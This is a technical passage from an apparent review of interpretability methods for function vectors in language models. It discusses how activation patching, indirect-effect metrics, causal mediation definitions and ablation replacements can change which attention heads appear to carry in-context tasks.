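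How inputs are paired with labels also matters more for the tasks in function-vector research than for classification. Davidson and colleagues found that, averaged over about 50 of these tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reached 82% accuracy with ten correct examples, 20% with shuffled labels and 13% with no examples. The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 did worse with shuffled labels (13%) than with no examples (18%). Todd and colleagues found a much larger gap between shuffled labels and no examples in GPT-J, but on only six tasks.

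Tasks with few possible answers pose a further problem, because a model can often be right by repeating an answer from the examples. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), the task of matching a musician to an instrument has only four answers, so the study also tests prompts whose examples exclude the correct one.

Such leaks mainly cause head scoring to miss some heads. A head that encodes "the answer is a capital city" has much the same output whether or not the pairs are correct, so restoring that output changes little. The function vector may still carry the format and the type of answer, because it includes the selected heads' complete outputs.

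Nonsense labels reveal nothing about the real answers, but a patch into a prompt that uses them has to overcome a strong push towards wrong answers. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) found that when examples carried labels such as "foo" and "vex", the model put 42 to 67% of its probability on the nonsense words. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which studies abstract patterns, uses a stricter method. It keeps the vocabulary, the response format and the target answer, but randomises the pattern separately in each example and in the query. It also discards any prompt that still contains the original pattern by chance.

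### Noise or replaced words

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, showed how much the choice of corrupted prompt can change a result. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Noise corruption adds large random numbers to the model's initial vectors for "The Eiffel Tower", while token replacement swaps that phrase for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum".

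In GPT-2 XL, researchers restored the outputs of five neighbouring multilayer perceptrons at a time, at the last token of the landmark's name. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, and earlier researchers had taken this peak as evidence that the model recalls facts there. With token replacement, the peak was hardly visible. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with token replacement, depending on how many layers were restored together.

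The two methods also found different attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When effects were measured by the probability of the right answer, noise found a head that detects the repeated name but none of those that copy the answer, while token replacement found a head that copies the answer but none that detects the repeated name.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal processing as well as removing information. In ordinary sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. With token replacement, they attended in the same way to the new correct name. With noise, they gave the two names 26% and 21%. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, since token replacement gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J. They recommend token replacement where possible, but don't call the results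 from noise illusory.

Shuffling labels is a kind of token replacement, but it makes nearly every pair in the list wrong, and such lists are presumably rare in a model's training data. Using correct examples of another task is closer to what Zhang and Nanda recommend, because both prompts are then ordinary.

### The inserted value

The stored activation can come from a single run or from an average over many. With a single run, the two prompts can match in everything, including the query, except the feature under study. But the activation may then already contain the answer. If both prompts end in "empty", a patch from a late layer may transfer the answer "full" rather than the task. Hendel and colleagues avoid this by using a dummy query, and Todd and colleagues by averaging over prompts with different queries.

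Averaging also removes differences between prompts for the same task. Wang and colleagues, who compute a separate vector for each prompt, tested prompts in which two of the three examples fitted more than one task, such as "Paris → Paris", which fits both capitalising a word and copying it. The function-vector heads attended more to the examples that showed which task was meant. Averaging over prompts with clear and ambiguous examples would hide how much the vector depends on the examples in each prompt.

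It also matters whether the researcher overwrites an activation or adds to it. Let $a$ be a head's output on the uninformative prompt and $\bar a$ its average output on prompts that show the task. Overwriting the head's output changes the residual stream by

$$\bar a - a$$

whereas adding the average changes it by $\bar a$. Part of a head's output may be the same on almost any prompt. Overwriting leaves this part as it was, while adding doubles it. The head scores of Todd and colleagues come from overwriting and their accuracies from adding, so the two measure different interventions.

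*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) subtracts the constant part. For prompts that end in a colon, the method subtracts each head's expected output at the colon, based on a general collection of text, from its actual output. Without any patching, it selects the heads with the largest remainders, then inserts only those remainders.

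Hendel and colleagues overwrite the whole residual stream at the arrow token, so the effect may come from what they remove as well as from what they insert.

### When a vector overrides the examples

This problem affects the experiment in which Hendel and colleagues inserted a vector for one task (B) while the model ran on a prompt with examples of another task (A). The last column of the table comes from their separate tests of seven models on queries without examples.

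| Examples (task A) | Vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no vector | Accuracy on B, with vector | Accuracy on B from a bare query, no vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 92% | 77% | 0% |
| Last item in a list | First item in a list | 95% | 78% | 30–96% |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 96% | 95% | 0% |

Hendel and colleagues don't report how often the model did task B in these prompts without the vector, but its accuracy on A puts an upper limit on this. An answer that is correct for A is normally wrong for B, so at most 8%, 5% and 4% of the answers could have been correct for B. The intervention therefore raised accuracy on B by at least 69, 73 and 91 points, which is strong evidence of steerability.

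The experiment is weaker evidence that the vector for B caused the whole change. The three LLaMA models name the first item of a list 77 to 96% of the time even from a bare query. If the experiment used one of them, deleting the information about task A might have been enough to make the model name the first item. A control with a vector that carries no task would show whether it was, but the paper reports none. The uppercase and "-ing" results are more convincing, because no model gave those answers from a bare query.

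The experiment does support the claim that the later layers rarely used the examples of task A to reverse the effect of the new vector, although they could still attend to them. This claim is narrower than Hendel and colleagues' conclusion that the model relies mainly on the vector. The examples may still have had some influence. With no examples in the prompt, the first-item vector reached at least 96% accuracy in six of the seven models, compared with 78% in this experiment. Hendel and colleagues mention the examples as a possible cause of the lower accuracy.

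Overriding the prompt's task with a patched vector doesn't show what the model relies on when nobody intervenes. In an ordinary prompt, the later layers may get the same task information both from the state at the final arrow and directly from the examples, and either source may be enough on its own. A patch that makes the two conflict shows which one determines the output, but not how much each contributes when they agree.

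The layer where the researcher intervenes also matters, because an override in the middle layers is more informative than one after the last layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the final position alone. Overwriting that residual stream would completely override any examples in the prompt, even if the model had used them directly in every layer.

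Other studies give reasons to doubt the inference. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that an inserted task vector works like a single representative example. If so, the model may learn from the vector for B as it does from other examples, but with the vector having a particularly strong influence. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the task vectors that models form on their own are often weak and mixed with information about the query. It proposes an additional training objective that encourages a separate task vector. This objective would be less useful if ordinary training reliably produced such a vector.

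To test whether the model normally relies on the vector, a researcher needs experiments without a second task. The researcher could keep the examples of task A and replace the state at the final arrow with the state from a shuffled-label prompt that ends in the same query. If accuracy on A falls, the model needed something in the original state that depends on the correct pairing of inputs and labels. The researcher could also leave that state unchanged and stop the later layers from attending to the examples. If accuracy on A doesn't change, those layers don't need direct access to the examples.

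## How is an indirect effect measured, and does the metric decide the result?

An indirect effect is the change in a model's output caused by changing one internal component while keeping the prompt the same. Todd and colleagues measured it for every attention head as a change in probability, and used the scores to choose the heads for their function vectors. Using a different measure, or counting different tasks, prompts or answers, can change how the heads rank.

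### The formulas

For one head and one shuffled-label prompt, Todd and colleagues define the causal indirect effect (CIE) as a difference between two probabilities. In simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{t,i}(a) = P_{t,i}(y \mid a \leftarrow \bar a^{\,t}) - P_{t,i}(y)$$

- $a$ is the head's output at the last token.
- $\bar a^{\,t}$ is that head's average output over prompts with correct examples of task $t$.
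- The arrow means that the researcher overwrites the head's output with this average.
- $P_{t,i}(y)$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$, the correct answer to the query, on shuffled-label prompt number $i$ for task $t$.

If the patch raises the probability of "full" from 5% to 12%, the CIE is 0.07. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over prompts and then over tasks:

$$\mathrm{AIE}(a) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{CIE}_{t,i}(a) \right)$$

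Here $N$ is the number of tasks and $n$ is the number of shuffled-label prompts per task. With 18 tasks and 25 prompts per task, each head's score in GPT-J is the mean of 450 differences. Scoring all 448 heads takes 201,600 patched runs.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms come from causal mediation analysis, which divides an effect according to the route it takes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease, so aspirin is a mediator. Let $Y(x, m)$ be a patient's outcome with ($x=1$) or without ($x=0$) the drug and with an amount $m$ of aspirin. Let $M_1$ and $M_0$ be the amounts of aspirin this patient would take with and without the drug.

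| Effect | Average of | Drug example | In-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$ | Give the drug and let patients take aspirin as they like | Replace the shuffled examples with correct ones |
| Natural direct | $Y(1, M_0) - Y(0, M_0)$ | Give the drug, but keep each patient's aspirin at its level without the drug | Use correct examples, but keep the head's output from the shuffled prompt |
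| Natural indirect | $Y(0, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$ | Withhold the drug, but give each patient the aspirin they would have taken with it | Keep the shuffled examples, but insert the head's output from the correct ones |

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in GPT-2. In one example, the treatment changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". The outcome was the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which rose from 0.14 to 13.1. They measured effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect was about 92.6. The mediators were individual neurons and attention heads. A researcher can run the same sentence through a model under any combination of treatment and mediator, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

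The direct and indirect effects in the table don't have to add up to the total. Pearl shows that they do in linear models, but language models are not linear. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the indirect effect with the treatment switched on, as $Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)$, and this version and the direct effect always add up to the total. It corresponds to a noising experiment, whereas the CIE comes from denoising. A head's CIE is therefore not the share of the total effect that passes through that head. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects roughly added up to the total for their prompts in GPT-2, but the definitions don't guarantee this.

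The CIE also differs from a natural indirect effect in the value it inserts. Natural effects set the mediator to the value it would have had for each individual, as *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains. Todd and colleagues instead insert the task average into every prompt, which is like giving every patient the average dose of aspirin. The two approaches can give different mean effects unless the outcome responds to the head's output linearly and in the same way in every prompt. Pearl calls an effect with the mediator at a fixed level "controlled", but only direct effects have a controlled version. The task-average patch fits better into the wider family of effects in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012), where the researcher may control the mediator's distribution in other ways.

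This difference affects which heads score well. Averaging cancels most of what a head contributes about a single query, which helps in a search for heads that carry the task. But it also gives too low a score to a head that combines the task with the query. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) comes closer to a natural indirect effect. For a task of labelling words as nouns, verbs or adverbs, the study stored each head's output at the final word of a correctly labelled prompt, then inserted that output into a prompt with the same words and shuffled labels. It also measured the effect by logit difference instead of probability.

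### Probability, logits and other measures

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token $w$ a raw score, the logit $z_w$. It converts these scores into probabilities by

$$P(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$. Let $r$ be the right answer, $r'$ a wrong answer that the researcher picks for comparison, and $D = z_r - z_{r'}$ the logit difference. The subscripts "sh", "pt" and "cl" stand for the shuffled, patched and clean runs; the clean run uses correct examples.

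| Metric | Effect of the patch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | $P_{pt}(r) - P_{sh}(r)$ | Depends heavily on the starting probability |
| Log-probability | $\ln P_{pt}(r) - \ln P_{sh}(r)$ | Hardly changes once the answer is near 100% |
| Logit difference | $D_{pt} - D_{sh}$ | Depends on the choice of wrong answer |
| Normalised logit difference | $(D_{pt} - D_{sh}) / (D_{cl} - D_{sh})$ | The same, and unstable if the clean and shuffled runs differ little |
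| KL divergence | Reduction in the distance from the clean run's full set of probabilities | Includes changes unrelated to the task |
| Accuracy | Change in the share of prompts with $r$ as the top answer | Stays the same unless the top answer changes |

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Researchers in the dispute over subspace patching use interchange accuracy and fractional logit difference, which are related to the measures in this table.

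Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most. Every component adds a vector to the residual stream, and logits depend on the residual stream almost linearly, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference but not to a probability. They note that the same increase of 2 logits can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. For example, it raises a probability of 0.2% to 1.5%, but one of 27% to 73%. When AIE is measured in probability, the same logit increase therefore produces a larger effect in tasks where the right answer starts at a moderate probability than in tasks where it starts out very unlikely.

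An invented example shows how the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two heads. The query is "empty", the right answer is "full", and the comparison answer is "vacant", a synonym of the query. On the shuffled prompt, the model gives "full" a probability of 10%, "vacant" 12%, and all other words together 78%, with no other word above 5%. On the clean prompt, these probabilities are 80%, 3% and 17%. Restoring head A adds 1.10 to the logits of both "full" and "vacant". Restoring head B adds 0.69 to the logit of "full" alone.

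| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "full" after the patch | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Probability of "vacant" after the patch | 25.0% | 10.9% |
| Effect on probability | **+10.8 points** | +8.2 points |
| Effect on log-probability | **+0.73** | +0.60 |
| Effect on logit difference | 0 | **+0.69** |
| Effect on normalised logit difference | 0 | **20%** |
| Reduction in KL divergence | **0.55** | 0.46 |
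| Top answer after the patch | "vacant" | **"full"** |

Head A ranks first by probability, log-probability and KL divergence, although it does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms. It may only indicate that the answer is an adjective. Head B ranks first by logit difference and is the better candidate for carrying the antonym task. But this ranking depends on the wrong answer used for comparison. With "chair" as the wrong answer, head A would score 1.10 and head B 0.69, so head A would rank first again. Logit difference removes only the effects shared by the right answer and the chosen wrong answer. To use it as evidence about a task, a researcher needs a wrong answer that a similar task would produce.

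Logit difference can also rise when a patch merely damages the model. The unpatched run often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so any disruption that evens out the probabilities will make the wrong answer less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately and computing several metrics, since extra metrics take little time to compute compared with running the model.

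### When the metric changes the conclusion

Zhang and Nanda also compared metrics on sentences like the one about Mary and John, in which "Mary" is the right answer. Two heads in GPT-2 small make the model less likely to predict the right name. When the researchers corrupted the sentence by replacing one name, they found both heads using logit difference or KL divergence, but only one using probability.

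The other head went undetected because a probability cannot fall below zero. In the corrupted run, the right name had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect meant a drop of at least 2.7 points. The missed head caused a drop of 2.2 points. In a harsher test, they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, which reduced the right name's probability to 0.05%. Using probability as the metric then detected neither head, but using logit difference still detected them.

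The metric also affected where in the prompt the model appeared to process facts. In the experiment with names of landmarks, Zhang and Nanda also restored outputs at the middle tokens of the name. With token replacement, the total effect at the last token of the name was 4.33 times that at the middle tokens by probability, but only 1.22 times by logit difference. With noise, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so which position had the larger effect depended on the metric.

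Some findings were the same under different metrics. When Zhang and Nanda used token replacement, they detected the same number of heads with probability as with logit difference in each of the four other groups they examined. Vig and colleagues repeated their analyses with several other measures of bias and reached the same conclusions.

For function vectors, the main risk is that the AIE misses heads that work against the right answer. Wang's search included heads with large direct contributions of either sign, and it found both heads that support the answer, called writers, and heads that work against it, called cancellers, in Pythia models. Todd and colleagues kept only the heads with the highest positive scores, so their vector would leave out a canceller even if its output carried as much information about the task as a writer's. Opiełka and colleagues report that most AIE scores are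 close to zero, with a long tail of high positive values. Some of this asymmetry may come from the metric, because a probability that starts low cannot fall much further.

Results disagree more when researchers use "in-context learning" to mean different behaviours. Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on prompts with examples more than removing induction heads did. But some earlier work had measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, removing induction heads did more damage in models with over 345 million parameters. Only accuracy on prompts with examples bears directly on whether a vector encodes a demonstrated task.

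### Choices that bias the scores

Averaging over tasks favours heads that many tasks share. Suppose one head raises the right answer's probability by 18 percentage points on antonyms and has no effect on 17 other tasks, while another raises it by 2 points on all 18. Their AIEs are 1 point and 2 points, so the general head ranks higher. This makes a head specific to antonyms harder to find. It also makes the claim that a few heads serve many tasks look stronger than it is, because the score favours heads that work across tasks. Wang and colleagues likewise keep heads that score highly across tasks. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) instead selects the top ten heads separately for each relation between objects in an image. This can find specialised heads, but each score is based on only one task's prompts.

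Scoring heads one at a time misses interactions between them, as in the AND and OR circuits. How much this matters depends on the component. Vig and colleagues changed the attention weights of all heads at once in several versions of GPT-2. The joint effect differed from the sum of the individual effects by only 0.7 to 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3.

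*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high. It finds heads that each contribute different information, and their combined outputs make the model add one. Scoring heads one at a time can therefore make the encoding of a task look more localised than it is.

One remedy is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the head that most increases the effect of the set chosen so far. With this method, Vig and colleagues needed only 10 heads to match the effect of changing all 144 in GPT-2 small. Another is to learn a weight for every head, as in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025), which argues that choosing a few heads and weighting them equally overlooks smaller contributions. However, having more adjustable weights makes it easier to overfit the training prompts.

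Todd and colleagues score only the first token of an answer, which can make a vector look better than it is. If the task is to name a country's capital, a model that just repeats the country's name is marked correct for Guatemala City, Panama City and Kuwait City. "San" counts as correct for both San José and San Salvador. The bias doesn't affect their antonym task, because they kept only words that are a single token. Vig and colleagues avoid the problem by using the geometric mean of the probabilities of all tokens in the answer. The method of scoring longer answers can also affect conclusions. In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the effects appeared concentrated in a few heads under one method but not under another.

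Finally, Todd and colleagues averaged head outputs only over prompts that the model solved, and excluded tasks on which examples didn't help it enough. This favours the claim that the vector encodes the task, because the average comes only from cases where the model's processing succeeded. It also leaves out failed prompts, which could help locate the error. If the heads' outputs were the same on those prompts, the heads were probably carrying the task correctly and the error was elsewhere, but if the outputs differed, the heads might have misrepresented the task. Todd and colleagues also checked their results without filtering the test queries, but they still built the vector only from solved prompts.

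### Selecting heads by the outcome

Todd and colleagues' method is partly circular. They choose heads whose outputs make the right answer more likely, add those outputs together, and report that the sum produces the right answer. This selection makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the final test adds the whole vector at once, including in prompts without examples.

A head can score highly partly by chance. Suppose that none of GPT-J's 448 heads had any real effect, and that each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The highest score would still be about 3 points. The top-scoring heads would appear to work on the prompts used to select them, but their effect would disappear on held-out prompts. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects sets of heads greedily and evaluates them on held-out data. It also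 repeats the selection with different weights on removing an effect and restoring it, to test whether the choice of heads depends on those weights.

The prompts used for averaging also need to be separate from the test set. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) builds its function vectors from prompts whose queries are the entire test set. The prompts don't contain the answers, but the model may have partly computed them by the time the heads produce their outputs. The average can then reflect how common each answer is in the test set, although each query has only a small influence on it.

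Held-out tasks test whether the selected heads matter beyond the tasks used to select them. Yin and Steinhardt randomly split 37 tasks into 26 for scoring heads and 11 for testing the effect of removing them, and added 8 new tasks to the test. Removing the selected heads reduced accuracy on these 19 tasks much more than removing random heads did. This is good evidence that the heads have a broader role, although four of the 8 new tasks were variations on tasks from the original collection.

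Comparing the selected heads with random ones tests whether the selection matters. For each task, Yin and Steinhardt added vectors from the selected heads to shuffled-label prompts, with 1,000 examples that they had not used for scoring, and ran the same test with vectors from random heads as a baseline. In most models, the main exception being Pythia 2.8B, vectors from the selected heads restored most of the accuracy that the model reached with correct examples. A random set is a fair comparison only if it resembles the selected set in other ways, such as the layers its heads come from and the length of the resulting vector. In their removal experiments, Yin and Steinhardt also drew random heads from specific layers.

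None of these tests establishes task content, because heads that signal only the type of answer could pass them all.

Choosing heads without reference to the right answer removes the circularity. If a vector built from such heads makes the model do the task, its success cannot be a result of choosing heads for their effect on the answer. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* chooses heads this way, ranking them by how far they deviate from general text. In a version of Gemma 2 with 208 heads, it compared the top ten by this measure with the top ten by AIE. Its own selection was fairly stable, with different splits of the data sharing seven to ten heads.

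## Does the model need these heads, and what should replace a removed activation?

Insertion experiments don't show whether a model needs the selected heads when its prompt contains correct examples, because other heads may supply the same information. To test this, researchers use ablation, in which they run the model on such a prompt, remove the heads' outputs and measure how far accuracy falls. A large fall is evidence of mediation, meaning that the unedited model relies on something these heads supply.

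Removing a head's output means replacing it with another vector, even if that vector is all zeros. The replacement determines which information is lost. For function vectors, one common replacement leaves the task information in place.

### Five replacements

Li and Janson (2024) compare the main ways to replace a removed activation in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Let $a(x)$ be a head's output on prompt $x$, and $D$ the set of prompts under study.

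| Ablation | Replacement for $a(x)$ | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Nothing from the head, not even what it adds to every prompt |
| Mean | The head's average output over $D$ | Whatever its outputs on $D$ have in common |
| Resample | Its output on another prompt drawn at random from $D$ | The same, plus details of the wrong prompt |
| Counterfactual | Its output on an altered version of $x$ that lacks the relevant information | Everything that $x$ and the altered version share |
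| Optimal | The constant vector $a^*$ that does the least damage on $D$ | Whatever a single constant can supply |

Noising with a shuffled-label prompt is a form of counterfactual ablation. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\; \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the original model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

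They propose this method because replacing an activation can do harm in two ways. It deletes information the model needed, and it may also mislead the later layers, which they call spoofing. Suppose we replace a head's output on an antonym prompt with its output on a prompt about capitals. The later layers lose the signal that the task is antonyms and receive a false signal that the task is capitals. Only the effect of losing the true signal measures how much the model needed the head's information.

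Mean and resample ablation delete only information that varies across $D$, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Their example is a tiny transformer that calculates the proportion of "x" among the letters so far. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it and makes the connection look necessary. The right result depends on whether working out the positions counts as part of the task.

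### The same-task average

Suppose a researcher ablates one of the selected heads by replacing its output with its average output over prompts for the same task. That average is exactly the head's contribution to the task's function vector, so the ablation removes details of the individual query but keeps the supposed task signal. Accuracy should then hardly change, even if the head carries the whole task.

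To see this, divide the head's output on a prompt for task $t$ into three parts:

$$a(x) = c + s_t + q(x)$$

Here $c$ is what the head adds to every prompt, $s_t$ is what it adds for task $t$, and $q(x)$ depends on the particular query and examples and averages out to zero over many prompts. The average over prompts for task $t$ is $c + s_t$, which still includes the task signal. The average over $N$ equally common tasks is

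$$c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u=1}^{N} s_u$$

which contains only one $N$th of the signal for any one task.

Suppose a single head carries the antonym signal (all figures are invented). The signal has a strength of 3 in prompts with correct antonym pairs and averages 0 in prompts for other tasks. In shuffled antonym prompts its strength is 0.5, because a list of adjectives is still weak evidence of the task. Accuracy on antonyms is 20% without the signal and rises by 20 percentage points for each unit of strength.

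| Replacement for the head's output | Remaining antonym signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 3 | 80% |
| Average over antonym prompts | 3 | 80% |
| Average over shuffled antonym prompts | 0.5 | 30% |
| Average over other tasks' prompts | 0 | 20% |

A researcher who used the antonym average would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the head, which accounts for 60 of the 80 points. An average over 20 tasks, including antonyms, would leave a signal of 0.15 and an accuracy of 23%, so averaging over a large mixture of tasks works almost as well as leaving the tested task out.

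Resampling from other antonym prompts has the same flaw, and so does optimal ablation if $D$ contains only antonym prompts. Optimal ablation searches over constants that include the mean, so the constant it finds can't do more damage than the mean does. $D$ has to include many tasks for the ablation to remove the task signal.

Replacing a head's activation with its same-task average is still useful as a control. An average over other tasks removes information about both the query and the task, so a head that only carries the query to the last token would also look necessary. The same-task average removes only the query information. If accuracy holds up with the same-task average but falls with the other-task average, the model needed something that is constant within the task and differs between tasks, which could be the task itself or a cue such as the type of answer.

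### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Earlier research had attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing induction heads lowered performance by up to 18.3% even on simple word-sequence tasks that the model had solved almost perfectly with ten examples. Removing a random 1% of heads lowered performance by at most 5.8% on any task with two possible answers.

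Yin and Steinhardt tested whether few-shot accuracy depends on induction heads or on function-vector heads. They gave every head in their 12 models two scores. The function-vector score is the indirect effect that Todd and colleagues used. For the induction score, they repeated a random sequence of 50 tokens and measured how much attention the head gave to the token after the current token's first appearance.

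They then ablated between 1 and 20% of all heads, starting with the highest-scoring heads on one of the two measures. They tested this on the 19 held-out tasks, which include translation, classifying news and naming a person's occupation, using 100 prompts per task and ten examples per prompt.

Function-vector heads and induction heads are mostly separate groups. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by each score had none in common, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. But the two scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score. Ablating many induction heads therefore removes function-vector heads too, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction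 heads, and vice versa.

| Heads ablated | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Function-vector heads | Largest loss, especially in larger models |
| Induction heads | Smaller loss, but more than for random heads |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still a substantial loss |
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as for random heads in models with over 1 billion parameters |

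In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head had similar effects. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads, and more so in larger models. They attribute the earlier findings to heads that have both properties.

The same-task average is unlikely to have distorted this result. Yin and Steinhardt describe their replacement as the head's average output across their task dataset. If that average mixes the tasks, it removes most of the signal for any one of them. They also found the same pattern when they replaced the outputs with zeros or with the output of a different head chosen at random, neither of which preserves a head's task average.

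The way the heads were chosen does favour function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose these for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts, but chose induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Heads chosen the first way are likely to matter more for few-shot accuracy, even on new tasks. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the model needs function-vector heads than that induction heads matter little.

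Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the test on three models of up to 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. One had an ordinary design, one had started small and gained layers by duplication, and one applied some of its layers twice. The researchers replaced each removed head's activation with its average over 29 tasks, none of which were among the 19 test tasks. In all three models, removing function-vector heads again reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. However, when the researchers removed larger shares of the induction heads, the two unusual models lost more performance than the ordinary one. How much a model needs its induction heads therefore depends partly on how it was built.

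### How much the method matters

Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a set of components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour. They ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Miller and colleagues examined a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. They measured its faithfulness by

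$$\text{faithfulness} = 100\% \times \frac{D_{\text{circuit}}}{D_{\text{model}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's discoverers had reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied three choices: mean or resample ablation, whole components or single connections, and all token positions or only those that the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%, which would mean that the circuit prefers the wrong name. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Even the number of prompts in the average mattered, with larger sets giving higher scores.

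Li and Janson compared replacements for single attention heads and multilayer perceptrons in the same model and on the same kind of sentence. For the median component, the optimal constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zeros. A constant contains no information about the individual prompt, so they attribute all the extra damage from the other replacements to spoofing. By this reasoning, about two thirds of a component's apparent importance under mean ablation, and almost nine tenths under zero ablation, does not come from removing information that the model needed.

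This conclusion holds only if information specific to each prompt is all that matters. An optimal constant for these sentences can still encode that the answer is a name, and replacing the activation with zeros removes that information. Some of the extra damage from zeros may therefore come from losing information that all the prompts share, which is what a researcher studying function vectors wants to test.

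The choice of replacement can reverse an ablation's result. In one of Wang's tasks, each prompt contains four pairs of numbers labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the pair's sum is divisible by 3. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model labelled 54.6% of new pairs correctly. Wang then ablated the writers, the heads that support the right answer. Accuracy fell to 31.2% when their outputs were replaced with zeros, but rose to 63.4% when they were replaced with the heads' average outputs for the task.

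With only two possible labels, a model that had lost only the information about the rule could still guess, so 31.2% suggests that the zeros also disrupted its processing. The average is also hard to interpret because, if it covers all the hidden rules, it removes the information about which rule applies but keeps the format and the possible labels. The conclusion also depends on the metric, since both replacements lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one, by 0.99 with zeros and 0.40 with the average.

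Other results depend less on the replacement. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated circuits in five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters, replacing activations with either zeros or averages. The accuracy losses from the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of whole attention heads and multilayer perceptrons, and 0.80 to 0.86 for circuits made of single neurons. The ablations that did the most damage were therefore mostly the same with either replacement, though the amount of damage was not necessarily the same.

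### Backup heads

A model can use a head and still perform well without it, because backup heads take over. An unchanged answer after ablation therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the ablated heads. In *Redundant Attention Heads in Large Language Models For In Context Learning*, copying the residual stream from a prompt with context into one without it first transferred the task at layer 12. Ablating all the attention heads in layers 10 and 11 hardly changed the model's answer, but it delayed the transfer to layer 14, and heads in layer 13 became strongly active. Ablating layer 13 as well delayed the transfer to layer 16.

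Several heads may also do the same work all the time. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a model with many induction heads. The model reached about 98% accuracy both with only its strongest induction head left and with only that head removed. Removing any other single head had almost no visible effect. The study found it more informative to remove all the induction heads except one, because the remaining accuracy then showed what that head could do alone.

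Even removing a whole group of heads can have no visible effect if its members' effects cancel out. On another of Wang's tasks, with a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, zeroing the writers lowered the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Zeroing the cancellers, which work against the right answer, raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups barely changed it. Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy from 54.6% to 61.4%.

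Little or no loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence against mediation, particularly when the researcher removes one head at a time. This is one reason to ablate groups of heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

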